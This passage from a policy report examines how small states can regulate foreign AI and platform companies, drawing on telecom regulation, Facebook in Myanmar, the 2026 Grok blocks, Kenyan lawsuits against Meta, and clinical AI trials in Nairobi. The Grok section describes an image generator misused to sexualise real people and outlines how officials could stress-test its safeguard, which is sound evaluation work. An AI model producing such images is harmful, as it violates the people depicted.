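A state can also make binding commitments to other governments. In February 1997, 69 governments agreed at the World Trade Organization (WTO) to open their telephone markets. In *The GATS and new rules for regulators*, Tuthill (1997) urged national regulators to learn what their governments had promised. About 63 of the 69 adopted all or part of a short "reference paper", according to the ITU, the United Nations agency for telecommunications.

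The WTO's *Telecommunications Services* (1996) is mainly about the "major supplier", which it defines as one able to materially affect the terms on which others take part in the market. This is usually the former monopoly. The government has to stop it from abusing its position and make it connect rivals' calls without discrimination, at prices based on cost. Duties to serve remote or poor customers must not favour one competitor over another. The country must also have a regulator that is independent of the telephone companies. A ministry qualifies if it has no commercial tie to any of them, as another ITU document explains, so a state with few officials does not need to set up a separate agency.

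Jamaica's regulator, the Office of Utilities Regulation, used these imported rules almost at once. In March 2000, Cable & Wireless proposed terms for connecting its new rivals. The regulator's *The Office's Position with Regard to Interconnect Charges and Services* (2000) cited both the new act and the WTO commitment as requiring fair, cost-based charges. The rules let a small regulator tell a much larger company that the matter was no longer open to negotiation.

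The paper is a limited restraint. A rival company cannot bring a WTO case itself and has to persuade its government to do so. Each state also chose how much to promise, and Jamaica's original commitment allowed the Cable & Wireless monopoly to continue until 2013. Lodge and Stirton see it less as an imposition on Jamaica than as a signal that the government was serious about competition. However, a treaty text has an advantage over copying the EU's AI Act, because nobody can add to a WTO member's commitments without its consent, whereas the EU can amend its law without asking the countries that copied it.

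### The Eastern Caribbean's shared regulator

Dominica, Grenada, Saint Kitts and Nevis, Saint Lucia, and Saint Vincent and the Grenadines together have roughly half a million people. In May 2000 they signed a treaty creating the Eastern Caribbean Telecommunications Authority (ECTEL). That November, Parliament gave the treaty the force of law in Grenada through the *Eastern Caribbean Telecommunications Authority Treaty Act* (2000). The World Bank's *Eastern Caribbean Telecommunications Authority (ECTEL)* describes ECTEL's structure as a council of the five ministers, a regional directorate, and a national commission in each state.

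The Eastern Caribbean Telecommunications Authority (ECTEL) manages the radio spectrum for its five member countries. It advises them on most other matters under its amended treaty (Attorney General's Chambers of Saint Lucia, *Treaty Establishing the Eastern Caribbean Telecommunications Authority*, 2023).

| Matter | What ECTEL does | What each state keeps |
|---|---|---|
| Licences for a particular company | Reviews the application and recommends a decision | Granting, suspending and revoking the licence |
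| Prices | Recommends a regional system based on cost | Putting it into effect |
| Disputes between companies | Gives an opinion, normally within 30 days, or arbitrates if asked | Referring the dispute and acting on the opinion |
| Breaches of a licence | Monitors with the national commission and recommends action | Enforcement |
| Service for poor or remote customers | Advises on spending | Running the fund that licensed companies pay into |

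Fees and spectrum royalties pay for the authority. If they fall short, the members make up the difference within 60 days of a request, and they get back any surplus. A state more than a year behind with its contributions can lose its vote. The council and the board both decide by majority, and each member has one seat on each, so the larger islands have no more votes than the smaller ones.

All five founders still belong to ECTEL, although any of them could leave with a year's notice. The ministers held their 49th meeting in February 2026, according to NevisPages' *Council of Ministers Reaffirms ECTEL's Role in Safeguarding Consumers Amid Emerging Technologies* (2026). That averages almost two meetings a year, when the treaty requires one. Antigua and Barbuda belongs to the regional organisation behind ECTEL but stayed out of ECTEL itself, and was unlikely to join in the foreseeable future,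 according to ICT Pulse's *Why Antigua & Barbuda may never join ECTEL* (2012).

It is harder to judge whether callers are better off. The five states negotiated a phased end to monopoly, but Jamaica and Barbados made similar deals at about the same time with their own regulators, so cheaper calls in Saint Lucia would not show that sharing a regulator helped. Enforcement is the most likely weakness, because each state still handles it separately. In Dominica, a small firm, Marpin, won a case against Cable & Wireless at the Privy Council in London, then the country's highest court of appeal, but in late 2001 it still had no access to the telephone network. ECTEL was barely a year old, but even a well-established ECTEL could only have recommended that Dominica act.

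### Approving equipment on a foreign certificate

Telephone regulators also approve equipment, because a badly designed router can disrupt other people's signals. Another ITU document lists this "type approval" among a regulator's key tasks and warns that regulatory expertise "is developed gradually". Testing a device properly takes a shielded chamber and specialist engineers, which a country of 100,000 people could not keep busy.

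Many small regulators therefore accept tests done elsewhere. A manufacturer has its device tested once at an accredited laboratory, obtains a certification such as the FCC's, and sends the small regulator the certificate, the test report and a fee. An official can look up the device's FCC number in a public database to check that the device on sale is the one that passed. An outside body reviews the test results for an FCC certification, but the European CE mark on most radio equipment rests on the manufacturer's own declaration.

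The national regulator has to do one check itself, comparing a device's frequencies with its own national plan. Many American devices transmit between 902 and 928 megahertz, a band that countries in the Americas set aside for such devices. In most of Africa, mobile phones use part of the same band, so a device that is harmless in Ohio could interrupt calls in Malawi. The Malawian regulator can do this check in a few minutes without a laboratory.

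ECTEL recommends equipment standards and approval procedures to its members. Setting up such a system takes time, even when regulators can rely on certificates issued elsewhere. In 2014, fourteen years after the treaty that created ECTEL, one of its engineers spoke at a workshop on helping Caribbean countries set up programmes for checking equipment (Augustin 2014).

### What a regulator loses when the company is abroad

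Jamaica's technology minister revoked the six licences of the mobile operator Caricel. The company then went to court in 2018 and lost at every stage, ending at the Privy Council in 2020 (Jamaica Observer, *Another rejection for Caricel*, 2020). The minister has no licence to revoke when a Jamaican uses a chatbot that runs in Virginia, and could at most tell local networks to block it, as Indonesia and Malaysia did with Grok.

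The internet calls of 1998 were an early form of this problem. Jamaica's new act could restrict them because the firms carrying them had satellite dishes and licences in Jamaica. Later services, such as messaging apps, needed neither. ECTEL's review of its first fifteen years (ECTEL 2016) included an article on whether to allow open competition from these "over the top" services. In 2026 the chairman of its council said ECTEL was "critically placed" to protect consumers as AI advances. But the amended treaty excludes "content services" from the communications that ECTEL covers, and a chatbot that reaches people over somebody else's network is probably a content service.

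A developer with no assets in the country also has nothing to fear from the state, so the problem that Levy and Spiller studied is reversed, and the country makes the investment that it cannot recover. Suppose a health ministry pays $400,000 a year for a clinic assistant built on a foreign model, and changing to another model at the same annual price would cost $1 million in retesting and retraining. If the ministry needs the assistant for two more years, the supplier could raise the price to almost $900,000 a year before switching became cheaper. If the developer retired the model, the ministry would have to pay the $1 million anyway.

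Regulation by contract is therefore still useful, but the contract has to restrain the company instead of the government. It could fix the price for a set period and require the supplier to report dangerous errors and give a year's notice before withdrawing the model. Agreements like those Rwanda and Kenya have made with AI developers could include such terms. These agreements should be short-term, since Jamaica's licence became obsolete in about eleven years and AI models change in months.

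Outside arbitration also seems to have advantages for the host state. A Malawian court can order a developer to pay damages, but the developer has no local assets to seize. Most countries, including the United States, enforce foreign arbitration awards under a 1958 convention, so Malawi could seek to enforce an award in California. The host state's law should still govern the contract, as Mehranvar and Brauch advise. But a claim has to be large enough to justify the lawyers' fees, and an award usually requires the developer to pay money rather than correct the model.

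Levy and Spiller's main lesson, that regulation should fit a country's institutions, applies to AI without much change. A country whose courts uphold contracts can write duties for AI suppliers into its procurement contracts. A country with weak courts but a strong bank supervisor may do better to start by regulating how lenders use AI. Running an open-weight model on a ministry's own machines is the equivalent of public ownership, since it frees the ministry from the developer but leaves it regulating itself.

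An AI version of the WTO reference paper would be harder to negotiate than the original. The original helped foreign companies enter markets that monopolies had closed, and the United States, home to many of those companies, pushed for it. Rules requiring AI developers to test in local languages or report deaths abroad would instead burden the exporting countries' own companies. Poorer states would need to offer something in return, such as access to public contracts.

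A foreign certificate for telecommunications equipment is useful because it identifies the exact device, lists measurable limits and shows who did the testing, and because customs officers can turn back a shipment without one. Customs officers could not enforce even a good certificate for a frontier model, because the model does not pass through customs. A ministry could still require a certificate before buying the model or letting its clinics use it.

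Sharing a regulator solves the shortage of experts but does not give countries power over the company. The advice of the Eastern Caribbean Telecommunications Authority (ECTEL) matters because ministers in its five member states can refuse or revoke licences, and spectrum royalties help to fund the authority. A shared AI regulator would have no spectrum to charge for, and its advice would matter only where member states control something the developer wants.

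That could be a site for a data centre. A developer that built one would again have a building and power lines it could not take away, although it could ship out the chips and sell them. It would probably ask for the kind of protection Cable & Wireless wanted, such as fixed taxes, guaranteed electricity and arbitration abroad. The government's best chance to ask for incident reports and testing in local languages would be before it signed, because afterwards the contract would restrain it too.

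## Facebook in Myanmar and Grok in Indonesia and Malaysia

Facebook reached people in Myanmar without a telephone licence that the government could withdraw. Grok, the chatbot built into Elon Musk's social network X, reached people in Indonesia and Malaysia the same way. Myanmar's government did little about hate speech on Facebook for several years. Indonesia and Malaysia blocked Grok within days of each other in January 2026, and X promised changes by the end of that month.

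### How Facebook became Myanmar's internet

In 2012, after decades of military rule, 1.1 per cent of people in Myanmar used the internet. The following year a partly civilian government opened the mobile market to two foreign companies, Telenor of Norway and Ooredoo of Qatar. The price of a SIM card fell from more than $200 to as little as $2, and by 2016 nearly half the population had a mobile subscription, according to Reuters' *Why Facebook is losing the war on hate speech in Myanmar* (2018).

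To win customers, the operators let people use Facebook without paying for data. Telenor's local chief executive said this was the operator's own idea. Most phones came with Facebook installed, and shopkeepers often set up customers' accounts, as BSR's *Human Rights Impact Assessment* (2018) describes. By 2018 Myanmar had about 20 million Facebook users, roughly as many as it had internet users.

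Although opening Myanmar's telecom market succeeded as a telephone reform, it gave the ministry authority over the licensed operators but not over Facebook, the service most customers bought a phone to use.

### The warnings and the reviewers

Facebook was warned of the danger as early as November 2013, when Aela Callan, an Australian film-maker studying online hate speech, met its head of communications and public policy at its California headquarters. Callan told Reuters that he put her in touch with colleagues who handled internet access and civil society groups, but with nobody who could deal with the problem. During 2014 the researcher Matt Schissler sent Facebook staff specific examples, including a page whose title promised genocide against Muslims. Schissler gave a talk at headquarters in March 2015, and the entrepreneur David Madden gave another two months later.

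The government also complained to Facebook. In July 2014 a false rumour that a Muslim man had raped a Buddhist woman spread on Facebook and elsewhere, and two men died in the riots that followed in Mandalay. Officials asked a consultant, Chris Tun, to contact the company, and briefly blocked Facebook when he could not get through. Tun eventually arranged meetings, and Facebook agreed to take reports by email. The company couldn't read the reported posts, so Tun's side had to translate them into English.

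Facebook's rules already banned attacks on ethnic groups. What it lacked was people who could apply the rules in Burmese.

| Date | Burmese-speaking reviewers | Active users in Myanmar |
|---|---|---|
| 2014 | 1 | not given |
| Early 2015 | 2 | not given |
| Later in 2015 | about 4 | 7.3 million |
| June 2018 | more than 60 | about 18 million |
| November 2018 | 99 | about 18 million |

In 2015 each reviewer had about 1.8 million users to cover, and by June 2018 about 300,000. The contractor that ran the review centre hired slowly during this period, which included the army's 2017 campaign. The user numbers and the reviewer counts for 2014 and 2015 come from Reuters. The later reviewer counts come from *Update on Myanmar* (Su, 2018) and *An Independent Assessment of the Human Rights Impact of Facebook in Myanmar* (Warofka, 2018), both written by Facebook managers.

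Until at least 2015, users had to navigate English menus to report a post. In one case, activists reported a photograph of an aid worker with a comment calling him a traitor to the nation. Facebook replied that the photograph broke no rule. After six weeks of complaints, an employee explained that the activists had reported the photograph and not the comment above it.

Facebook's software was at first little help in finding hate speech in Myanmar. More than 90 per cent of phones there displayed text in Zawgyi, a local font system that Facebook's tools handled badly. Reuters found a post from August 2017 that used a slur and urged readers to kill every Muslim they saw. Facebook's automatic translation was "I shouldn't have a rainbow in Myanmar." Of the hate speech Facebook removed in Myanmar at the end of 2017, it had found only 13 per cent before a user reported it. That share rose to 52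 per cent by the middle of 2018 and 63 per cent by the autumn, so engineers were able to improve detection once they worked on it.

Facebook could have afforded to hire 100 reviewers in 2014. Reviewers at the contractor's office in Kuala Lumpur earned up to $1,000 a month, so 100 of them would cost about $1.2 million a year in wages. Facebook's profit in 2017 was $15.9 billion, or about $1.2 million every forty minutes. No authority made the company hire them. Publicity did in 2018, after some 700,000 Rohingya, a mostly Muslim minority, had fled Myanmar.

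### What the United Nations and Facebook's own consultants concluded

In August 2018 a United Nations fact-finding mission, drawing on 875 interviews, concluded that Myanmar's senior generals should be investigated and prosecuted for genocide against the Rohingya. The *Report of the Independent International Fact-Finding Mission on Myanmar* (UN Human Rights Council, 2018) called Facebook "a useful instrument for those seeking to spread hate" and said the company's response had been slow and ineffective, although it had improved in the months before the report.

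The mission did not find that Facebook caused the killings. The army had oppressed the Rohingya for decades before smartphones reached the country, and soldiers carried out the operations under a single command. The mission wanted an independent examination of how far posts had led to violence. It regretted that Facebook could not supply country-specific data on hate speech, which outsiders needed to judge whether the company's response was adequate.

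That month Facebook banned 20 people and organisations, including the army's commander-in-chief, Min Aung Hlaing. It also removed 52 pages, some of which had posed as independent news while passing on the army's messages.

Facebook had meanwhile commissioned BSR, a non-profit consultancy, to assess its effect on human rights in Myanmar. BSR consulted about 60 people during two visits. Local groups told it that the company's rules were mostly fine but poorly enforced. BSR recommended that Facebook publish enforcement figures for Myanmar and prepare for the 2020 election. Warofka, presenting the assessment, accepted that the company had not done enough before 2018.

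The assessment is more useful on conditions in Myanmar than on Facebook. Facebook paid for it, though BSR kept editorial control. BSR said that judging how well Facebook's processes worked was outside the assessment's scope, and cautioned against overestimating Facebook's link to the abuses. *Human rights impact assessment in Myanmar* (2018), a critique on the international law blog Opinio Juris, called the assessment "anodyne" and disputed the press's reading of it as a confession.

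### Why no authority in Myanmar stepped in

Lack of capacity is part of the explanation. Myanmar had no independent communications regulator. The government published a draft law to create one in May 2017 but never sent it to parliament, and a senior official worried that the country had too few people qualified to be commissioners. Facebook had no staff, office or data in the country, so a regulator would have had no local site to inspect.

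But the state did have some power. The 2013 telecommunications law let ministries order operators to suspend services in an emergency, and officials had shown in 2014 that they could block Facebook. By 2017 they had no wish to act against hatred of the Rohingya. The mission found that the authorities condoned the hate speech and echoed it in their own rhetoric. The army appointed a quarter of parliament and chose the home affairs minister, and the constitution put it beyond civilian control. A regulator that tried to remove the commander-in-chief's posts would have been acting against the most powerful man in the country.

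Myanmar's government used its communications laws against other people. At least 61 people faced prosecution for online speech between June 2016 and May 2017, many under a clause that punishes "disturbing" or defaming someone over a network with up to three years in prison. A regulator with more staff would have answered to the same government and might have prosecuted more of them.

Local volunteers did much of the work a regulator would have done. When Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's founder, credited the company's systems with catching dangerous messages sent in September 2017, six Myanmar organisations replied, "We believe your system, in this case, was us." The organisations had no staff for this work and no power to make Facebook respond.

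Poorer countries often ask foreign technology companies to open a local office, and most of the people BSR consulted wanted Facebook to have one in Myanmar. Others feared that the government would threaten staff or seize equipment to force Facebook to remove posts and hand over data. BSR doubted whether Facebook could have banned the generals if it had had employees in Yangon. If a country instead asks an AI developer for a named contact who works abroad, it gets most of the benefit of a local office, and a hostile government can't arrest the contact.

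### The Grok blocks of January 2026

Around the turn of 2026, people were using Grok's image generator to undress real women, and some children, in photographs. On 3 January Malaysia's communications regulator sent formal notices to X and to xAI, Grok's developer, demanding effective safeguards. X replied on 7 January, the regulator sent further notices on the 8th, and X replied again on the 9th. According to SoyaCincau (2026), the regulator found both replies inadequate because they relied mainly on users to report harmful images.

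Indonesia blocked Grok on 10 January 2026, and Malaysia did so the next day. They were the first countries to block it, according to Michigan Public's *Malaysia, Indonesia become first to block Musk's Grok over AI deepfakes* (2026). LexisNexis noted that the Philippines followed.

Indonesia and Malaysia acted against Grok under existing rules for online content, without needing a law on AI. Indonesia relied on Article 9 of a 2020 ministerial regulation, which requires operators of online services to ensure that their services do not contain, facilitate or spread prohibited content, according to VOI's *Komdigi Temporarily Blocks Access to Grok*. Malaysia cited Section 233 of its Communications and Multimedia Act of 1998, which covers obscene and offensive content sent over a network.

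Malaysia restored access on 23 January, two days after officials met X's representatives. According to Bernama's *MCMC Lifts Temporary Access Restriction On Grok* (2026), the regulator said X had confirmed that the required measures were in place. The regulator also promised to keep monitoring. Indonesia took longer to restore access. Tanamal's *Indonesia takes hard line against Elon Musk over deepfakes* (2026) reports that X had assured the ministry by mid-January that it would act against accounts that misused Grok. But the ministry waited for a written commitment and announced a conditional return on 31 January. MARKETECH APAC (2026) quotes a senior official describing the commitment as the basis for evaluation and "not the end of the monitoring process". The ministry can test X's measures and block Grok again.

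The blocks were only one of the reasons X changed Grok. Just before them, X had limited image generation to paying users, which critics called incomplete because an abuser could subscribe. In mid-January it announced that Grok would no longer edit pictures of real people into revealing clothing, even for paying users, and that it would block users from creating such images wherever they were illegal. Britain, India, France and the European Union were also pressing the company, so nobody can say how much the Indonesian and Malaysian blocks achieved by themselves. The blocks were faster than the European procedure. The European Commission's *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act* (2026) announced a formal investigation on 26 January, three days after Malaysians regained access to Grok.

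X made part of the protection depend on whether the images were illegal locally, so a smaller country that had never prohibited them could not count on that part.

### What a blocking order needs and what it costs

To block a service, an authority needs evidence of harm, legal power over network operators and a list of web addresses. In the Grok case the images were the evidence, so regulators in Indonesia and Malaysia did not need to know how the model worked. The two states could not reach the company behind Grok, but they could order network operators to block it, and the operators obeyed because they hold local licences.

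Deciding when to lift the block is harder, because somebody has to check whether the fault is gone. For sexualised images the check is simple. Officials could photograph a few consenting colleagues and try 300 times, in the local languages, to make the chatbot undress them in the pictures. If every attempt fails, they can be about 95 per cent confident that the safeguard misses fewer than one such request in a hundred, because a safeguard that missed one in a hundred would block all 300 attempts only 5 per cent of the time (0.99^300). The test does not cover tricks the officials did not think of, but it is better evidence than the company's word.

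The method works less well for harm that an official cannot see on a screen, such as a wrong dose in a little-tested language.

A block also takes the service away from everybody. Most Grok users in Malaysia were presumably not making sexual images, and they lost it for 12 days. The loss was mild because they had other chatbots. Blocking Facebook in Myanmar in 2017 would have cut most people online off from their main source of news, and would also have cut off the activists who were documenting the abuse.

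Users can get round a block by disguising their location, and people set on making abusive images have more reason to do so than people who want help with homework. A block also doesn't stop users in other countries. Someone in Texas could still have made a sexual image of a Malaysian woman and posted it on X, which remained available in Malaysia. That risk fell only when X changed Grok for users everywhere.

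The most serious drawback of letting governments block online services is that they also use this power against critics. In 2015 Malaysia's regulator blocked Sarawak Report, a website that had investigated corruption around the prime minister. Myanmar's army seized power in February 2021 and within days ordered operators to block Facebook, where people were organising protests. Kenya's parliament gave a state committee the power to block websites without asking a judge, and the High Court struck the provision down in July 2026 for violating freedom of expression, as allAfrica's *Kenya* (2026) reported. A safer rule would let a regulator block immediately only for a few kinds of content, such as sexual images of real people, and make it go to court within days to keep the block in place, though this would protect people only where judges are independent.

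### Suing Meta in Kenya

Kenyans have tried to hold Facebook's owner, Meta, responsible through the courts. *Jurisdiction over Meta Inc. in Kenyan Courts* (Nothias, 2026) covers three lawsuits. Daniel Motaung, who reviewed Facebook posts in Nairobi for a contractor called Sama, sued in May 2022 over working conditions and mental health care. In March 2023, after Meta closed the Nairobi operation, 183 of its moderators sued for unfair dismissal. They are seeking $1.6 billion, according to AP.

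A case similar to Myanmar's occurred in Ethiopia in autumn 2021, during the war in the Tigray region. Facebook posts accused Meareg Amare, a Tigrayan chemistry professor, of links to rebels. Three weeks after the first post, men followed him home and shot him dead. His son, another Ethiopian and a Kenyan human rights group sued Meta in Nairobi in December 2022, arguing that Facebook's algorithms had amplified hatred. They want a compensation fund and enough moderators who know the local languages.

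Meta argued each time that it was an American and Irish company with no business in Kenya. The judges disagreed, on several grounds:

- Meta offers its products to Kenyans and earns advertising revenue from them.
- It was the "true employer" of the moderators, who used its software.
- Moderators working in Kenya had handled the content at issue in the Ethiopian case, as Capital FM's *Kenya's High Court affirms jurisdiction over Meta violations in Ethiopia* reported in April 2025.

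Kenya's Court of Appeal upheld jurisdiction in the two labour cases in September 2024. The High Court let claimants serve papers on Meta in California, so a company cannot avoid a Kenyan lawsuit merely by having no address in Kenya.

These rulings only allow the cases to go ahead. In February 2026, a judge postponed long-awaited rulings in the moderators' cases, allAfrica reported, and the dispute was still running in November (Ngugi, 2026, *Meta Faces Fresh Pressure Over Content Moderators' Mental Health*). The Ethiopian case was due back in court that month, and the High Court has sent it to a larger bench. If the claimants win and Meta does not pay voluntarily, they would have to ask an American or Irish court to enforce the judgment.

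A company can also avoid jurisdiction based on local workers by hiring elsewhere, as Meta did when it closed the Nairobi operation. Local revenue is a stronger basis, and it would cover an AI developer that sells subscriptions in Kenya. Local workers could also be a basis for jurisdiction over AI developers, since Sama's staff in Nairobi once labelled abusive text for OpenAI.

Unlike blocking orders, the Kenyan cases do not depend on the government. *Meta Returns to Kenya's High Court Over Hate Speech in Ethiopia* (Gathimba, 2026) argues that Kenya's government, eager for outsourcing jobs, has effectively taken Meta's side, but the judges let the claims proceed anyway. They have also given Ethiopians a hearing outside Ethiopia, whose state was a party to the war. The Rohingya had no such court in their region.

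### Nigeria's competition penalty

In July 2024 Nigeria's Federal Competition and Consumer Protection Commission fined Meta $220 million after a 38-month investigation of WhatsApp's privacy policy. The commission found that Meta had used its dominance to impose the policy, shared Nigerians' data without proper consent and treated them worse than users in places with similar laws, such as Europe. A tribunal upheld the fine in April 2025. Faced with this and smaller penalties from two other Nigerian agencies, Meta told a court it might have to close Facebook and Instagram in Nigeria, but it kept them open.

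The fine equalled about half a day of Meta's worldwide revenue in 2024. The reasoning behind it may be more useful than the money, because a regulator can show that a company treats Nigerians worse than Europeans by comparing its terms and settings in the two places, without examining the technology itself. An AI developer that ran a safeguard in Germany and switched it off in Nigeria would be open to the same charge. A safeguard that is on everywhere but works badly in Hausa would be harder to challenge, because someone would have to measure the difference.

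### Which of these a small market could use

Any state with licensed networks, however small, can issue a blocking order, but whether the company responds depends on what it stands to lose. Indonesia has more than 280 million people, and its communications minister said in February that platforms which take "traffic and profits from Indonesia" must obey its law, VOI reported. Malawi's government could make the same demand, but it would have much less effect because Malawi is a much smaller market.

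Suppose a developer earns $2 a year from each user, looks one year ahead, and would have to spend $3 million to build a safeguard that a government demands. The developer gains by complying if the country has more than 1.5 million users. A country with 300,000 users is worth $600,000, so the developer would accept being blocked there. Once it has built the safeguard for another country, switching it on in one more might cost $50,000, which 25,000 users would cover. A small state therefore does best to demand what a larger one has already obtained. After January 2026, for example, any government could ask for the restriction on Grok's images by citing Indonesia's terms.

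Small countries can also combine their markets. Ten with 300,000 users each would be worth $6 million to the developer, twice the cost of building the safeguard. The assumed $2 per user is the weak point, because many people in low-income countries use free versions that earn the developer almost nothing. At ten cents a user, even switching on an existing safeguard would not be worth the cost. The developer would then have to be motivated by its reputation or its hopes for later growth.

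A competition fine is riskier for a small state, since a company that threatens to leave Nigeria might actually leave Malawi. Imposing one also requires investigators, lawyers and years of work. COMESA, a common market of 21 African states that includes Malawi and Kenya, has a competition authority that acts across its members, and a company facing a case there would risk losing far more users.

Lawsuits depend least on market size, because a case needs one injured person and a judge willing to hear it. They also take money and time. Foxglove, a British non-profit, supports all three Kenyan cases, and the oldest is in its fifth year. If a country lacks independent courts, it may be better to help its citizens sue in a neighbouring country that has them.

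## Developers' agreements with the governments of Rwanda and Kenya

Rwanda and Kenya signed cooperation agreements with Anthropic in 2026. A government that a developer wants as a partner can set conditions before anyone uses the product. Blocking orders, fines and lawsuits come after the harm, and a developer may ignore them if the country is small.

### The two agreements with Anthropic

Rwanda's agreement with Anthropic is a three-year memorandum of understanding, the company's first formal agreement to work with an African government across several sectors. Anthropic will support Rwanda's plan to eliminate cervical cancer and its efforts against malaria and maternal deaths. Government programmers get Claude and Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, along with training and API credits. The memorandum also incorporates an education deal from late 2025, which included 2,000 Claude subscriptions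 for educators, AI training for public servants and a learning assistant for eight African countries.

The announcement by Rwanda's Ministry of ICT and Innovation, *Government of Rwanda and Anthropic strengthen partnership to advance AI*, gives much the same account. Neither announcement includes the text of the memorandum or the price of the educators' subscriptions after the agreement ends. Both contain general commitments to responsible use, but no terms on patients' data, testing, incident reports or liability.

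Kenya signed a joint declaration with Anthropic in New York on 22 September 2026. According to Capital FM's *Kenya, Anthropic sign framework for responsible AI cooperation* (2026), the declaration covers AI skills, research, public services, safety and evaluation, and uses of AI in education and health. It allows ministries and agencies to set up their own programmes with the company, and Kenyan law will govern any use of government data in those programmes. According to Bwire's *Kenya Signs AI Cooperation Deal with Anthropic* (2026), the partners will also assess the safety and performance of advanced AI systems.

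Kenya has announced more on safety than Rwanda has. But as far as press reports show, Kenya's declaration sets no deadline for reporting incidents, assigns no liability for harm and has no terms for ending the cooperation. Diarra (2026) reports in *Kenya AI Public Administration Deals Signed In New York, No Money Yet* that it also comes without money.

The promise to follow Kenyan law covers only what that law requires. A patient whose records leaked could complain under the Data Protection Act, but the promise adds no duties on testing or incident reporting, because Kenya's AI bill has not passed. A ministry that wants those duties has to write them into its own programme with Anthropic, which the declaration allows.

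The declaration came twelve days after Anthropic published its report on the Kenyan influence operation, and Whitehead (2026) noted the timing in the headline of *Kenya Signs Responsible AI Declaration With Anthropic*. The report probably did not prompt the declaration, because Kenya's technology envoy, Philip Thigo, had already discussed a partnership with Anthropic's chief executive in California in July, as *Kenya courts global AI firms in push to accelerate digital transformation* (Lusige, 2026) reports. But Anthropic now investigates misuse in Kenya while seeking business from the Kenyan government, and the 2027 election is approaching. A clause confirming that the cooperation doesn't restrict what Anthropic publishes about misuse would protect both sides from suspicion.

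### The clinic programme of OpenAI and the Gates Foundation

OpenAI, by contrast, is entering Rwanda's health system with a charity, the Gates Foundation. In January 2026 the two committed $50 million in funding, technology and technical support to bring AI to 1,000 African primary care clinics by 2028, according to OpenAI's *Horizon 1000* (2026). HLTH's *Gates and OpenAI Team Up to Pilot AI Solutions* (2026) reports that the programme starts in Rwanda and is expected to expand to Kenya, South Africa and Nigeria. The tools will help health workers with patient intake, triage, referrals and medical information in local languages, and will follow national clinical guidelines, according to GeekWire.

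The commitment works out at $50,000 a clinic, part of it in technology rather than cash. That could pay for a good deal of testing. But one of the two funders also supplies the technology. The other, the Gates Foundation, has less reason to avoid an unfavourable result, so it should choose and pay the evaluators.

Rwanda benefits from having both OpenAI and Anthropic in its health sector. The health ministry could compare their models by asking both the same dosing questions in Kinyarwanda, and each company would know that the other was available.

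### Technology prosperity deals

The United States also makes AI agreements, called technology prosperity deals, with other governments. Munga (2026), in *A Kenya Technology Prosperity Deal Could Help Washington Secure Durable AI Partnerships*, describes them as non-binding memorandums. Washington signed deals with the United Kingdom in September 2025, Japan and South Korea in October 2025, and Sweden in May 2026. No African country has one. The deals commonly cover faster AI innovation, aligned regulation, shared standards and exports of the "full stack" of American chips, data centres, models and applications.

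Munga wants Kenya to be the first African signatory, because American companies need help with fragmented rules and scarce finance, and Kenya needs partners to build its own capabilities. She warns that a badly designed deal could lock the country into one supplier's technology. Broader disputes can also disrupt a deal, as when the United States paused its deal with Britain during a trade dispute.

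For a country with little AI regulation, the promise to align regulation is the most important part of such a deal. The British, Japanese and Korean deals all include commitments on "pro-innovation" AI policy. Kenya's draft law takes its risk tiers from the EU, so a similar commitment would push Kenya away from the EU's approach. A non-binding deal could not stop parliament from passing the bill, but American negotiators could cite it whenever Kenya proposed an obligation on an American developer.

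Alignment can help the weaker partner. In April 2024 the United States and Kenya announced cooperation on AI safety, research and standards, with support from the US AI Safety Institute (Digital Policy Alert, *Announced US-Kenya cooperation agreement on Artificial Intelligence and Digital Upskilling*). Aligning with American test methods would give Kenyan officials methods they could use. By July 2026 the two countries were discussing the alignment of data governance, in talks that included the American Chamber of Commerce (Whitehead 2026, *Kenya Meets US Embassy and AmCham Delegation on AI Cooperation*). Any prosperity deal Kenya signs should state that local-language testing and incident reporting are compatible with alignment.

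### Two studies of the same assistant in Nairobi

The value of these agreements depends partly on whether the tools help. The best evidence from African clinics comes from Penda Health, which runs 16 primary care clinics in and around Nairobi. Its assistant, AI Consult, reads a clinician's notes in the background during a visit but leaves every decision to the clinician. It shows a green mark if it finds no problem, a yellow one for moderate concerns, and a red warning that the clinician must read before continuing.

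*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) compared clinicians who had the AI assistant with clinicians who did not, across 39,849 patient visits at 15 clinics. Independent doctors reviewed a selection of the notes for mistakes. Clinicians with the assistant made 16 per cent fewer diagnostic errors and 13 per cent fewer treatment errors. The assistant prevented one diagnostic error in about every 18 visits and one treatment error in about every 14.

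Those numbers also imply that treatment errors were common. One in 14 visits is about 7 in 100, and if that is 13 per cent of the treatment errors, clinicians made a treatment error in more than half of their visits without the assistant and in nearly half with it.

The study has two important weaknesses. First, the reviewing doctors judged written notes, and an assistant that prompts clinicians to write fuller notes can make care look better without changing it. The largest improvement, a 32 per cent fall in errors, was in recording the patient's history. Second, of the 18 authors, ten worked at Penda and seven at OpenAI, whose GPT-4o model the assistant used. They did report a less flattering result. In the AI group, 3.8 per cent of patients later said they were not feeling better, against 4.3 per cent in the other group, a difference that could easily be chance.

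A randomised trial then tested whether patients recovered. PATH, a global health non-profit, announced it in March 2025 (PATH (2025)), and *Nature Medicine* published the results in the summer of 2026 as *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, by Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues. The trial randomly assigned 103 clinical officers, who provide most primary care in Kenya, to work with or without the assistant. The officers treated 9,691 patients between April and July 2025, and experts decided which patients had a treatment failure within 14 days.

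Treatment failed for 2.2 per cent of patients in the AI group and 2.0 per cent in the control group, according to ReachMD. If the groups were equal in size, that is about 107 failures compared with 97. Notes and treatment plans improved, and antibiotic costs fell, but patients did not measurably recover more often.

The trial leaves open whether the assistant is useful. With so few failures, chance could move the difference by about 0.6 percentage points in either direction, and the margin is wider because each clinician treated many of the patients. The result is compatible with an assistant that prevents nearly a fifth of treatment failures and with one that increases them by more than a third. Most people who visit a primary care clinic get better anyway, so even a useful assistant has few failures to prevent. It might help more over months than over 14 days, for instance with high blood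 pressure.

Other clinics may also get different results. Penda had electronic records from 2017, a quality team, and software that reminded clinicians of treatment guidelines. With that simpler software and other improvements, adherence to guidelines rose from 40 to more than 90 per cent within a year, before Penda used a language model. A rural clinic without this preparation makes more mistakes for an assistant to catch, but may have nobody to adjust the warnings or persuade staff to heed them. Even at Penda, the first version of the assistant reached only about 60 per cent of visits.

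OpenAI and the Gates Foundation announced their programme about six months after the favourable study and about five months before the trial appeared. Devex's *Africa's AI health moment is here. The evidence says proceed carefully* notes how widely the study's figures circulated. An official who had relied on them would have expected much larger benefits for patients than the trial found.

### Whether an agreement can do a regulator's work

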